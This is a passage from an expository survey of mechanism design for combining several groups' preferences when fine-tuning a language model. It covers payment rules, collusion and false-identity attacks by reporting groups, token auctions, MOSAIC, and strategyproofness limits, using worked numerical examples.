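With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound on group 1's gain is 0.2, a sixth of its honest utility, but the KL penalty makes the actual gain much smaller. By the previous section's formula for the loss from a lie, the error lowers an honest group's utility by at most $w_i^2\epsilon^2/(2\lambda)$, or 0.005 here. Group 1 could recover that loss only if it knew the direction of the error. However, $\epsilon$ must bound the error on every response, including kinds of response that no annotator has seen, and this condition is harder to meet.

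*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a mechanism that learns people's costs from their feedback, bounding the gain from lying by bounding the learning error. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, when optimisation is imperfect, an advertiser can gain from lying at most the amount by which the honest outcome falls short of the optimum. In the early-stopped training run in the previous section, group 1 gained 0.013 by claiming a third member, which is exactly this limit.

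### One extra training run per group

Each group's charge depends on $\pi_{-i}$, the model trained without that group, so a provider with 20 groups has to train 21 models to release one. Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts that both replace $\pi_{-i}$ with the best model from a smaller set.

| | Saved checkpoints | Early-stopped runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models to choose from | Those saved while training the shared model | Those from a short run on the other groups' reports |
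| Extra training | None | One short run per group |
| Honesty always optimal | No | Yes |
| Charges never negative | Yes | No |

A smaller set can only lower the charge, so an honest group still never ends up with negative utility. But Theorem 4.11 implies that a truthful rule that never pays anyone cannot charge less than the affine maximiser payment, so any shortcut that undercharges must either lose truthfulness or sometimes pay a group.

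With checkpoints, the payment rule is no longer truthful, because a group's report affects which models the provider saves. The clinic can easily exploit this dependence in the running example, though Sun and colleagues expect that to be too complicated for groups. Suppose the provider saves the initial model, a halfway model and the final model. In the halfway model, the combined scores have had half their effect. To charge the clinic, the provider finds which of these is best for group 1 after subtracting the KL penalty. When everyone is honest, the three models score 1.200, 1.293 and 1.357, so the final model is best and the clinic pays nothing instead of 0.046. If the clinic reports 0, 1, 1, its best lie in the game without payments, the scores are 1.200, 1.259 and 1.281. It still pays nothing, and its valuation rises from 0.496 to 0.535, so it gains by lying.

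Early-stopped runs avoid this problem because the clinic's report has no effect on a run that leaves the clinic out. Suppose each such run stops a quarter of the way through. Group 1 then pays 0.178, but the clinic's charge is −0.064, so the provider pays the clinic. The provider's net revenue falls from 0.254 to 0.114. A provider that cares more about honest reports than about revenue should prefer this shortcut.

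### Costs and refunds

Even the exact charges may not cover the cost of training, because they measure how far each group moves the model, which has no particular relation to that cost. If the clinic shared the emergency department's preferences, total charges would fall from 0.254 to 0.175, although the model would suit both groups better.

Nisan describes the same difficulty with a public project. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and two citizens value it at 8 and 7. Each pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, so they pay 3 and 2, and the government must cover the remaining 5. Payment equivalence makes this shortfall unavoidable for any individually rational mechanism that builds the bridge exactly when its total value exceeds its cost. A fine-tuning provider can charge every group an additional flat fee without affecting honesty, but a group that expects little from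 the model may then refuse to join. The fee works best where participation is mandatory, as with departments of a single firm.

The opposite complaint is that the charges take money from the groups, as in the party example. A commercial provider can count that money as revenue, but losing it is a problem for groups that own the provider together and want the charges to cancel out. Honest reporting stays optimal if each group's refund doesn't depend on its own report, but such refunds cannot match the charges exactly.

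If each group in the running example has one or two members and the rewards stay the same, total charges are 0.105 when both groups have one member, 0.254 when only one of them has two, and 0.406 when both have two. Group 1's refund may depend only on the clinic's size, and the clinic's only on group 1's, so total refunds over the two equal-size cases must equal total refunds over the two unequal-size cases. The charges add up to 0.511 in the equal-size cases and 0.508 in the unequal-size cases, so refunds could return nearly all the money in these four cases, but not all of it.

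*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which documents economic theory developed with AI agents, records a similar failure. Its author claimed that a set of payments balanced exactly, and an AI critic refuted the claim with a mixed derivative, the continuous version of this comparison. The proposed fallback is the AGV mechanism, which replaces the dominant-strategy guarantee with a Bayesian one.

The direction of the imbalance depends on the setting. In federated learning, where participants train a model together without pooling their data, contributing takes resources. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that the planner has to make net payments to the participants. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) achieves exact balance, with payments between pairs of participants that sum to zero. But in the game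 it studies, participants adjust their behaviour repeatedly during training, so it does not show how to avoid the limit when groups report their reward models only once.

### Collusion and false identities

The truthfulness proof does not cover groups that coordinate their reports, and two such groups can do better by lying. Suppose the clinic claims to like all responses equally and, in return, group 1 reports one member instead of two. The two false reports cancel, so the provider trains the same model. But the clinic now pays nothing, and group 1 pays 0.051 instead of 0.208. Group 1's utility rises from 1.200 to 1.357 and the clinic's from 0.450 to 0.496, while the provider loses the same total in payments.

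Such a deal is hard to keep because honesty is still each group's best response, whatever the other reports. If group 1 goes back to reporting two members, its utility rises further, to 1.403, while the clinic's falls to 0.407, less than before the deal. Collusion is therefore a greater danger among groups that can sign contracts or deal with each other repeatedly, as hospitals in one city do.

A group can also collude with itself by registering under several names. Suppose group 1, which has two real members, enters as several one-member groups that all report its true rewards:

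| Group 1 registers as | Total charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| One group of two | 0.208 | 1.200 |
| Two groups of one | 0.103 | 1.305 |
| Four groups of one | 0.129 | 1.594 |
| Ten groups of one | 0.027 | 1.951 |

In the second row, the model is the same as in the first and nobody has invented any members, but the charge is half as large because each identity pays only for the change it makes when the others, including its own copies, are already there. With ten identities, group 1 controls the model almost completely. It keeps 1.951 of the 2 it could get if the model always produced its favourite response, and the clinic's valuation drops to 0.211. The charge makes it unprofitable for group 1 to overstate its size under a single name, but not when it spreads the same claim over several names.

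Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) studies auctions in which buyers invite other buyers, and says that few of these mechanisms resist false identities and "virtually none offer collusion resistance". It also reports a proof that deterministic auctions of this kind can produce arbitrarily low welfare and revenue in the worst case if they resist Sybil attacks and never run a deficit. A fine-tuning provider has a simpler defence, because it can check that a hospital exists before letting it report. It also has to decide who counts as one group, since even two real departments of the same hospital pay less if they register separately.

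## Other designs that use payments

Sun and colleagues require a complete reward model from every group and, to calculate exact charges, an extra training run per group. Other designs avoid one or both requirements by changing what participants report or when the provider combines the reports. Most come from online advertising, where companies want to influence a chatbot's answers and fine-tuning a new model for each question is impractical. Advertisers play the role of the groups in these designs.

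### Bidding for each token

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) proposed the token auction in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. Each advertiser has its own language model and submits a single number as its bid. To write a text, the auctioneer gets a probability distribution over the next token from every model, combines the distributions according to the bids, draws a token and repeats. The advertisers pay token by token, and nobody trains a new model. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the token auction first among the lines of work on language models that have taken shape since 2023.

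Dütting and colleagues assume that advertisers can lie about their bids but not about their models' distributions. The auctioneer has direct access to the models, and the researchers think it implausible that a company could work out how to distort its next-token probabilities so that the finished text suits it better.

They study two ways of combining the distributions. Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that advertiser $i$'s model gives to token $t$, and let $\beta_i$ be the advertiser's share of all bids. The linear rule takes the weighted average, $q(t) = \sum_i \beta_i\, p_i(t)$. The log-linear rule multiplies the probabilities instead,

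$$q(t) \propto \prod_i p_i(t)^{\beta_i}.$$

If each group has fine-tuned the same initial model on its own rewards with the same $\lambda$, then by the exponential formula for fine-tuning, the log-linear rule gives the model that training on the weighted average of the rewards would have produced. With bids of 2 and 1, the emergency department and the clinic would get the same probabilities as from the provider that averaged rewards. The match is exact only when the output is a single draw. Over a whole text, the rule rescales the probabilities at every token, so the result differs from combining the probabilities of complete answers.

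The auction ranks distributions only where an advertiser's preference seems beyond dispute. An advertiser prefers $q$ to $q'$ if, for every token, $q$ is at least as close as $q'$ to the probability the advertiser's own model gives, and on the same side of it. An advertiser whose model gives (0.6, 0.4) prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), but the definition does not rank (0.8, 0.2) against (0.5, 0.5).

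Dütting and colleagues then impose two requirements. An advertiser should pay more if and only if it gets a better distribution, and the other advertisers' bids should not affect which of its possible bids would get it a better distribution. They prove that any auction with both properties is equivalent, after relabelling the bids, to one in which a higher bid never gives the bidder a worse distribution.

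Unlike the log-linear rule, the linear rule has this property. Suppose two advertisers' models give three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). With equal bids, the log-linear rule gives the first token a probability of 5/9, although both models give it 0.5. An advertiser that raises its bid from zero therefore moves that token's probability away from the 0.5 both advertisers want.

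For rules with this property, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have changed the token in its favour. Suppose there are two tokens, advertiser 1's model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, advertiser 2's gives 0.2 and 0.8, and advertiser 2 bids 1. Under the linear rule, the first token's probability is 0.2 if advertiser 1 bids nothing and 0.5 if it bids 1. The auctioneer fixes a random number before looking at advertiser 1's bid, and this number determines a threshold above which the first token appears. If the threshold is one third, an advertiser that bids 1 gets the first token and pays one third. It pays nothing if the second token appears, or if the first would have appeared anyway. On average, it pays

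$$z_i(b_i) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{b_i} \Big[\lVert q(b') - p_i\rVert_1 - \lVert q(b_i) - p_i\rVert_1\Big]\, db',$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions.

The average charge for a bid of 1 is 0.116. If advertiser 1 values each unit of probability moved towards its preferred distribution at 1, it gains 0.3 and keeps 0.184 after the charge. With a bid of 3, it would gain 0.45 but pay 0.382, leaving 0.068. Under this simple valuation, the best bid is always the true value.

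The protection does not extend to the distributions. If advertiser 1 submits a model that always produces the first token while still bidding 1, the token's probability rises to 0.6 and the average charge to 0.155. The advertiser keeps 0.245 instead of 0.184. The token auction therefore makes the weights truthful only if the auctioneer can trust the preferences, which are harder to check for groups that share a model.

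### Reporting preferences as probabilities

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, protect the reports that the token auction takes as honest. Their participants are human labelers. Instead of picking the best of several answers to a question, labeler $i$ divides a probability of 1 among them, giving answer $a$ the share $P_i(a)$. The provider pools these reports before training:

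$$\bar P(a) = \frac{\big(\sum_i P_i(a)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \big(\sum_i P_i(a')^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

The provider chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the plain average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it gives the log-linear rule with equal bids. As $\alpha$ goes to minus infinity, each answer's share depends only on the lowest probability any labeler gave it. If the reports come from rewards on a common scale, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i(a)}$, pooling the reports amounts to combining the rewards. The case $\alpha = 0$ then averages them, and very negative values come close to taking the lowest reward for each answer.

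Without charges, a single labeler can have a lot of influence. Park and colleagues give an example with the lowest-probability rule in which one labeler's honest report would be (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8). If the dissenter reports honestly, the pooled result is (1/3, 2/3). If the dissenter instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the pooled result is exactly the dissenter's honest report of (0.6, 0.4), no matter how many people disagree.

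To remove this incentive, they assume that each labeler wants the pooled distribution to be as close as possible to their own. A labeler's loss is the distance $d$ between the two, plus a cost. The provider picks the distribution with the smallest total distance to all reports and charges labeler $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, \bar P) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p).$$

This is the pivot payment with distances in place of lost value, and it makes honesty a dominant strategy for the same reason. Park and colleagues also prove that for each finite $\alpha$, the pooling formula minimizes the total of some distance, so suitable payments exist for the whole family. For $\alpha = 0$, the distance has to be $d(P, q) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P)$. Using $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q)$ gives the plain average.

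With two labelers whose true reports are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), the rule for $\alpha = 0$ yields (0.380, 0.620). Labeler 1 is at a distance of 0.098 from this result and pays 0.086, for a total loss of 0.184. Reporting (0.9, 0.1) instead would make the result exactly (0.6, 0.4), but labeler 1's total loss would rise to 0.382, more than twice the loss from reporting truthfully.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that each labeler wants the model's answer probabilities to be close to their own. A labeler who reports (0.6, 0.4) would be unhappy with a model that always gave the first answer, whereas in Sun and colleagues' game, a group gains whenever the model produces its favourite response more often. The provider also has to know how much each labeler cares about the distance. If labeler 1 minds it twice as much as the formula assumes, their best report is about (0.73, 0.27).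 The theorem uses a distance chosen to fit the pooling rule, and real labelers may not measure their dissatisfaction that way.

Charging labelers is unusual, since companies normally pay them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges as a tax, or that a company could adjust what it pays each person. Labeler 1 would accept the charge if the alternative were a model built on labeler 2's report alone, which would mean a loss of 0.335. Someone who will never use the model has no such reason to take part.

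After pooling, the provider draws each training label from $\bar P$ and trains one model on the labels without a separate reward model. The truthfulness proof covers the pooled distribution, not the finished model. Training also penalises departures from the initial model, so the finished model may not match the distribution that labelers paid to influence.

### Reweighting sampled answers

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, keep the fine-tuning objective, the sum of rewards minus a KL penalty, but skip the training. They object that the token auction is easy to manipulate once advertisers can misreport their models. An advertiser may also pay for tokens that turn out to be useless. For example, it could win every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the next token, which would have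 been its name.

Their mechanism, called MOSAIC, works with complete answers. To respond to a user's question, it takes these steps:

1. A generating model $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ writes $M$ candidate answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$.
2. Each advertiser reports its reward for every candidate, and the auctioneer adds these rewards to get a score $S(y_j)$.
3. The auctioneer returns one candidate, choosing $y_j$ with probability proportional to

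$$\frac{\pi_0(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}\; e^{S(y_j)/\lambda}.$$

The fraction corrects for the choice of generating model. An answer appears among the candidates in proportion to $\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)$, so after the correction its expected total weight is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{S(y)/\lambda}$. This is the formula for the optimally fine-tuned model before rescaling. As $M$ grows, the observed weights approach their expected values, so the distribution of the returned answer approaches the optimum. Soumalias and colleagues prove this for any generating model that can produce everything the initial model can. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many candidates.

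The initial model would rarely mention a particular brand if it generated the candidates. If it produces a suitable answer once in a million attempts, twenty candidates will almost certainly not include one, however much the advertisers would pay. Soumalias and colleagues therefore add short descriptions of the advertisers to the prompt. If this makes an answer a thousand times more likely to appear, the correction divides its weight by a thousand, so the limit stays the same. In their experiments, about twenty candidates were enough to come close to that limit.

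MOSAIC's computation grows with the number of candidate answers, $M$. For answers of $L$ tokens and $n$ advertisers, it runs a model $M(L + n + 1)$ times. With twenty candidates of 200 tokens and two advertisers, that makes 4,060 runs, compared with 400 for the token auction. The auctioneer can generate the candidates in parallel because they do not depend on one another, so the user need not wait much longer than for an ordinary answer.

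The payment rule follows from a general fact about truthful mechanisms, which Rochet's work on cycle monotonicity established. If an honest advertiser's reward for a candidate rises slightly, its utility must rise by that amount times the candidate's probability. The only functions that satisfy this for every candidate have the form

$$u_i = \lambda \log \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\pi_0(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}\, e^{S(y_j)/\lambda} + C,$$

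where $C$ does not depend on the advertiser's report. Soumalias and colleagues set $C$ so that an advertiser with a reward of zero for every candidate has a utility of zero. Without this adjustment, an advertiser with little to contribute could profit just by taking part.

With that choice, an honest advertiser keeps $\lambda(\log Z - \log Z_{-i})$, where both sums run over the candidates only. This is the affine maximiser payment applied to a smaller set of outcomes. Soumalias and colleagues reject VCG because it is no longer truthful when the auctioneer cannot find the exact optimum over all possible models. Their own rule finds the exact optimum among distributions over the candidates it has drawn, so honesty is optimal for any $M$, even if the output is still far from the fine-tuned model's.

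The running example shows this with a poor sample. Suppose the initial model generates four candidates at $\lambda = 1$ and produces $a$ once, $b$ once and $c$ twice. This set favours the clinic over the emergency department (group 1). If both groups are honest, the mechanism returns $a$ with probability 0.389, compared with 0.472 in the fully trained model. Group 1 pays 0.226 and keeps 1.006. If it reports 1, 0, 0 instead, the probability of $a$ rises to 0.554, but its charge rises to 0.456 and it keeps only 0.920.

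The KL penalty also guarantees some revenue when there is little competition. If group 1 were the only participant in the fully trained version, it would pay 0.184 for moving the model away from its starting point, whereas a lone bidder in an ordinary auction without a minimum price would pay nothing.

Soumalias and colleagues call their mechanism "almost" individually rational, meaning that an honest advertiser never ends with negative utility if its rewards for all candidates are zero or more. Advertisers can submit a language model in place of rewards, and the mechanism then uses $\log(\pi_i(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the reward. This is negative for any answer $y$ that the advertiser's model $\pi_i$ is less likely to produce than the initial model $\pi_0$. An advertiser with negative rewards for all the candidates may therefore end with negative utility. Sun and colleagues' standard form would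 remove this exception because its rewards are non-negative.

The advertisers' descriptions of themselves are the one report left unprotected, because the proof treats the candidate answers as fixed even though the descriptions affect them. An advertiser that exaggerates its description could get more answers that mention it into the candidate set, where its rewards then count. The design relies on the auctioneer to check that descriptions are accurate, which is easy for "offering online music lessons" but harder for a hospital department's account of what its patients need.

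### When groups also know what users want

So far, each participant has known only its own preferences. But a rehabilitation clinic may also know something about patients that would help everyone choose a better answer. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who report both their preferences and such information, and who may lie about either.

They prove that ordinary payments, which depend only on the reports, cannot always secure honesty and the best outcome at the same time, because a group can pass off its own preference as information about users. Suppose the clinic and the emergency department must agree on the length of an answer. Users want 300 words, but only the clinic knows this, and without its report everyone would expect 200. The department wants whatever users want, and the clinic wants 100 words more. In units of 100 words,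 the department's ideal is 3 and the clinic's is 4. Each group's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal, so the total loss is lowest at 3.5.

Suppose the clinic must pay the department's loss, calculated from the reports. If the clinic reports honestly, its own loss is 0.25 and it pays 0.25. If it instead claims that it has no special preference and that users want 400 words, the answer has 400 words. That is the clinic's ideal, so its own loss is zero. It also pays nothing, because the department seems to be satisfied according to the reports.

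No other payment formula solves this problem in general. In the example Bergemann and colleagues use for their proof, a payment that deters lies about information must contain a term that multiplies the clinic's preference by its information, but a payment that deters lies about preferences cannot contain such a term.

Their solution delays part of the payment until the provider has learnt more about users. Clicks on links, follow-up questions and time spent on an answer may show what users wanted. The provider still chooses the outcome from the reports alone, but it calculates the other groups' losses from the later data. If the clinic gets its 400 words and the data then show that users wanted 300, the department's loss is 1. The clinic pays 1 for its lie, whereas its total loss would have been 0.5 if it had been honest.

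The pivot version also rewards useful information. Without the clinic, the department would have chosen 200 words and lost 1. An honest clinic therefore receives 1 for preventing this error and pays 0.25 for moving the answer towards its own taste, so the provider pays it 0.75. A provider using this rule must budget for such payments, whereas under the affine maximiser rule it never pays a group.

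The guarantee is a posterior equilibrium: honesty is best for each group whatever the others know and prefer, provided that the others report honestly. This is weaker than DSIC, because false information from one group can make another group's honest report lead to a poor outcome. How closely honesty is optimal also depends on the data:

- If the data reveal exactly what users want, the guarantee is exact.
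- If the estimate is right on average and each group's payoff is linear in what users want, the guarantee is also exact.
- If the estimate only becomes accurate as data accumulate, a group may gain a little by lying. Under smoothness conditions, this gain shrinks to zero at about the same rate as the error in the estimate.

The data must also show what would have happened under other choices. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of an auction for one advertising slot, where the winner pays per click. Suppose advertiser 1 values a click at 3 and gets clicks from 10 per cent of viewers, while advertiser 2 values a click at 2 and gets clicks from 50 per cent. The slot should go to advertiser 2, because it is worth 1 per viewer to advertiser 2 and only 0.3 to advertiser 1. But advertiser 1 can claim that every viewer will click, win the slot and pay 2 for each actual click. It then makes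 a profit of 0.1 per viewer, and the auctioneer never observes how many clicks advertiser 2 would have received. A provider that learns only from reactions to its own model's answers may have the same problem.

For language models, Bergemann and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which corresponds to the initial model. With a KL penalty, the best output distribution $\pi^*$ follows the exponential formula for fine-tuning, with each reward replaced by its expected value given everyone's reported information about users. Writing $\hat v_j$ for group $j$'s valuation according to its reported preferences and the later data, group $i$ receives

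$$t_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(\pi^*) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) + h_i,$$

where $h_i$ does not depend on its report. With the pivot choice of $h_i$ and exact data, an honest group's expected utility is again $\lambda(\log Z - \log Z_{-i})$, except that $Z_{-i}$ now leaves out both the group's rewards and its information.

Bergemann and colleagues let the reference model depend on the groups' reported information, and they omit the proof that honesty remains optimal. With such a reference model, a group can benefit from lying. Suppose one group gives response $a$ a reward of 1 and response $b$ a reward of 0, with $\lambda = 1$. The reference model produces $a$ with probability 0.9 if the group says that users want $a$, and with probability 0.1 if it says they want $b$. When users want $b$, the group's utility, leaving out $h_i$, is 0.159 if it reports this truthfully and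 0.935 if it lies, because the lie also changes the reference model from which the provider measures the penalty. Fine-tuning avoids this problem when the initial model is fixed.

Like Sun and colleagues' proof, the argument also requires that no group's payoff depend directly on another group's preferences.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Participants in all these designs report numbers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, from October 2025, uses comparisons instead. It studies the allocation of resources such as electricity. A planner needs households to shift some heating or laundry to other times, and each household has a private cost that it cannot easily state in money.

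The planner asks each household to compare $K$ pairs of allocations, chosen to be as informative as possible. It assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that its answers follow the preference formula that RLHF uses. It estimates the weights from the answers, then calculates the lowest-cost allocation and the VCG payments as if the estimates were exact.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, no pattern of false answers can raise a household's utility by more than

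$$\epsilon_K = \tilde{O}\!\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}\right)$$

compared with honest answers. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and slowly growing factors. The reasoning is the same as for errors in reward models. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and the number of possible allocations does not enter it. The same bound limits how far an honest household's utility can fall below zero, provided that some allocation costs it nothing.

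A second version repeats the process over $T$ rounds, in which the planner alternates between asking questions and using what it has learnt. The periods of use grow longer as the estimates improve. While the planner asks questions, it pays every household a fixed amount, so false answers bring no immediate benefit. The total gain from lying grows no faster than about $d\,T^{2/3}$. The bound on the gain per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds.

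Sun and colleagues bound a group's gain if the error in its reward model is at most $\epsilon$. The result for the comparison-based mechanism fills a gap in the theory of fine-tuning by showing how many comparisons such accuracy might take. The theorem applies only when the number of comparisons, $K$, exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, each household needs more than 55 comparisons. The requirement is discouraging for language models, whose last layer typically has about 4,000 features, because each group would then need about eight million comparisons.

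The mechanism also requires the planner to assume how consistently each household answers. Households compare options and do not state money values, so the planner uses this assumption to convert their choices into money. For example, a household that picks the cheaper option 73 per cent of the time is taken to save one unit by doing so. If a household answers more consistently than assumed, the planner will overestimate its costs.

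An older approach pays for labels directly. Rawat points to peer-prediction methods, such as the Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, which pay people for subjective answers that nobody can check against a correct one. These methods can encourage careful work from labelers who have no stake in the result. They are less suited to groups that will use the model, because a group may give up a small payment to get a model it prefers.

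The table compares these designs with the affine maximiser payment. In the third column, "reward" covers any report of preferences, "weight" covers sizes and bids, and "information" means knowledge of what users want.

| Design | One trained model? | Report it protects | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Reward and weight | That a unit of reward is worth the same money to everyone |
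| Dütting and colleagues | No, it mixes the advertisers' models at each token | Weight | Each advertiser's output distribution |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, trained on the pooled probabilities | Reward | That labelers' dissatisfaction follows the chosen distance |
| Soumalias and colleagues | No, it picks one of several sampled answers | Reward | The advertisers' descriptions of themselves |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Not necessarily, the theory sets an output distribution for each prompt | Reward and information, if the others are honest | The later data about users |
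| *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* | No, it allocates resources | Reward, up to the learning error | The list of features and the consistency of people's answers |

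## Designs without payments and the limits proved for them

A hospital may accept a charge for moving a shared model towards its own preferences, but a volunteer who labels responses probably won't, and many providers can't practically bill the people whose feedback they use. Without payments, the training rule alone has to make honesty optimal. A rule that meets the DSIC condition without payments is usually called strategyproof. The basic limits on strategyproof rules come from voting theory.

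### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings of several alternatives. With two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative that the voter likes less. With three, lying can help the voter's favourite, as in the earlier Borda example, where a minority pushed down its favourite's main rival by ranking it below a response that nobody wanted. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, which always pick the favourite of one fixed voter.

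Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that choose the winner by lottery, where a voter gains from lying if the lie raises their expected utility. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of rules, each of which either depends on a single voter or can only pick one of two alternatives fixed in advance. Voting theorists call the second type a duple.

Payments can avoid the limits set by both theorems because everyone prefers a smaller charge for the same model, which rules out some rankings over combinations of models and charges.

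### Why honesty can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these theorems to training. They consider $k$ labelers whose rewards may rank the responses in any order, and they leave out the KL penalty. Any training method then defines a voting rule, in which the method is run on labelers whose rewards match the voters' rankings and the winner is the response that the trained model produces. If the method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too, so the rule must take one of the forms that Gibbard described.

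Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that labeler. All ten share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each, and value everything else at almost nothing. A model that always produces the shared choice gives them a total of 9.9. A dictatorship produces one labeler's favourite, for a total of about 1, even if the dictator is drawn at random. A duple can produce the shared choice only if it is one of the two responses fixed in advance. If any of 1,000 responses could be the shared choice, at least one of them has no more than a 0.2 per cent chance of being among those two.

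Theorem 3.5 generalises the example. Every strategyproof method has cases where average welfare falls short of the optimum by $(k-1)/k$, on a scale where each labeler's favourite is worth 1. By Corollary 3.6, the method achieves at most $1/k$ of the optimal welfare in such cases. More data would not help, because the argument applies even when the provider knows every reported reward exactly.

The proof treats every rule that depends on one voter as a dictatorship, but Gibbard's theorem also allows rules that let the voter choose from a restricted menu. These rules can do better in the example. If the provider keeps each response with probability one half and a randomly drawn labeler chooses from what is left, the model produces the shared choice about a quarter of the time. The limit holds again in a harsher example where each labeler ranks 99 private favourites above the shared choice.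 A menu then leads to the shared choice only if it includes that response and leaves out all 99 favourites, and in the worst case no way of drawing menus achieves this more than 1 per cent of the time.

The factor $k$ is a bigger concern with many labelers than with a few groups. If the emergency department has two members, the clinic has one and each group's largest reward is 1, a dictatorship of the department always achieves at least two thirds of the highest possible total. In the running example it achieves the full total, because the department's favourite, $a$, also has the highest combined score.

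### The pessimistic median

A method can avoid the $k$-fold loss if the labelers' preferences and the available models have more structure. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs for labelers whose rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable. Each labeler compares $n$ pairs of responses that the provider has selected, and the algorithm then takes five steps:

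1. For each labeler, calculate the maximum likelihood estimate of the weights.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set that very probably contains the weights the labeler used. Its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Collect the medians from all possible picks.
4. Score every possible model by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
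5. Choose the model with the highest score.

Taking the median discourages labelers from lying. In an example with three labelers and two features, training can set the model's average level of each feature anywhere between −1 and 1.

| | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the provider knows the weights exactly, both medians are positive, so the model is as brief and as warm as possible. Labeler 3 prefers long answers. Under an averaging rule, Labeler 3 could reverse the model's behaviour by reporting −2 for brevity, which would pull the mean down to −0.27. The median would stay at 0.3 because Labeler 3's weight is already below it. Reporting a weight above the median could only make brevity more likely. The same reasoning holds for every labeler and every feature,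 so without estimation errors the method is exactly strategyproof.

Estimation errors weaken this guarantee. If the provider knows each brevity weight only to within 0.4, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. A brief model could be bad and a long-winded one even worse, so the pessimistic choice is a model with an average brevity of zero. If labeler 2 claims a weight of 0.5 instead of the true 0.3, the lowest possible median rises to 0.1 and the model becomes fully brief, which is worth 0.3 to labeler 2.

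Theorem 4.1 limits such gains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. The coverage number $\kappa_i$ is large if some achievable model relies on features that labeler $i$'s comparisons hardly tested. It depends on the pairs and not on the labels, so the labeler cannot influence it. Guarantees of this type usually require good coverage of the best model only. Here the provider needs good coverage of every model, because a liar might steer training anywhere.

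The constant $C$ may be large because it grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Someone with strong preferences nearly always chooses the same way, so their choices reveal little about how strong those preferences are. When the largest possible reward rises from 1 to 5, $C$ grows about thirtyfold.

If everyone is honest, the average welfare lost compared with the optimum is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

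where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the labelers' data cover the best model. The same bound holds if labelers follow any dominant strategy, which may involve exaggerating a weight but never reversing its sign. The term with $\sqrt{k}$ in the denominator is the price of using a median when welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The other term comes from estimation errors, which can add up across labelers. Going from 10 to 40 labelers roughly halves the first term, but to halve the second as well, each labeler would have to make about 64 times as many comparisons.

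The first term relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their mean as the number of labelers grows, which happens in symmetric populations but not in skewed ones. If 60 per cent of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1. The algorithm then avoids the feature, and average welfare is 0.68 below the optimum no matter how many labelers there are.

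The algorithm also requires that each feature can be set independently, so that the achievable combinations fill a box. This assumption lets it avoid the $k$-fold limit. The proof of that limit gives each response its own feature, so a model can produce one response more often only by producing others less often. Language models have similar trade-offs, since a very short answer can hardly cover every exception.

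### Impact space

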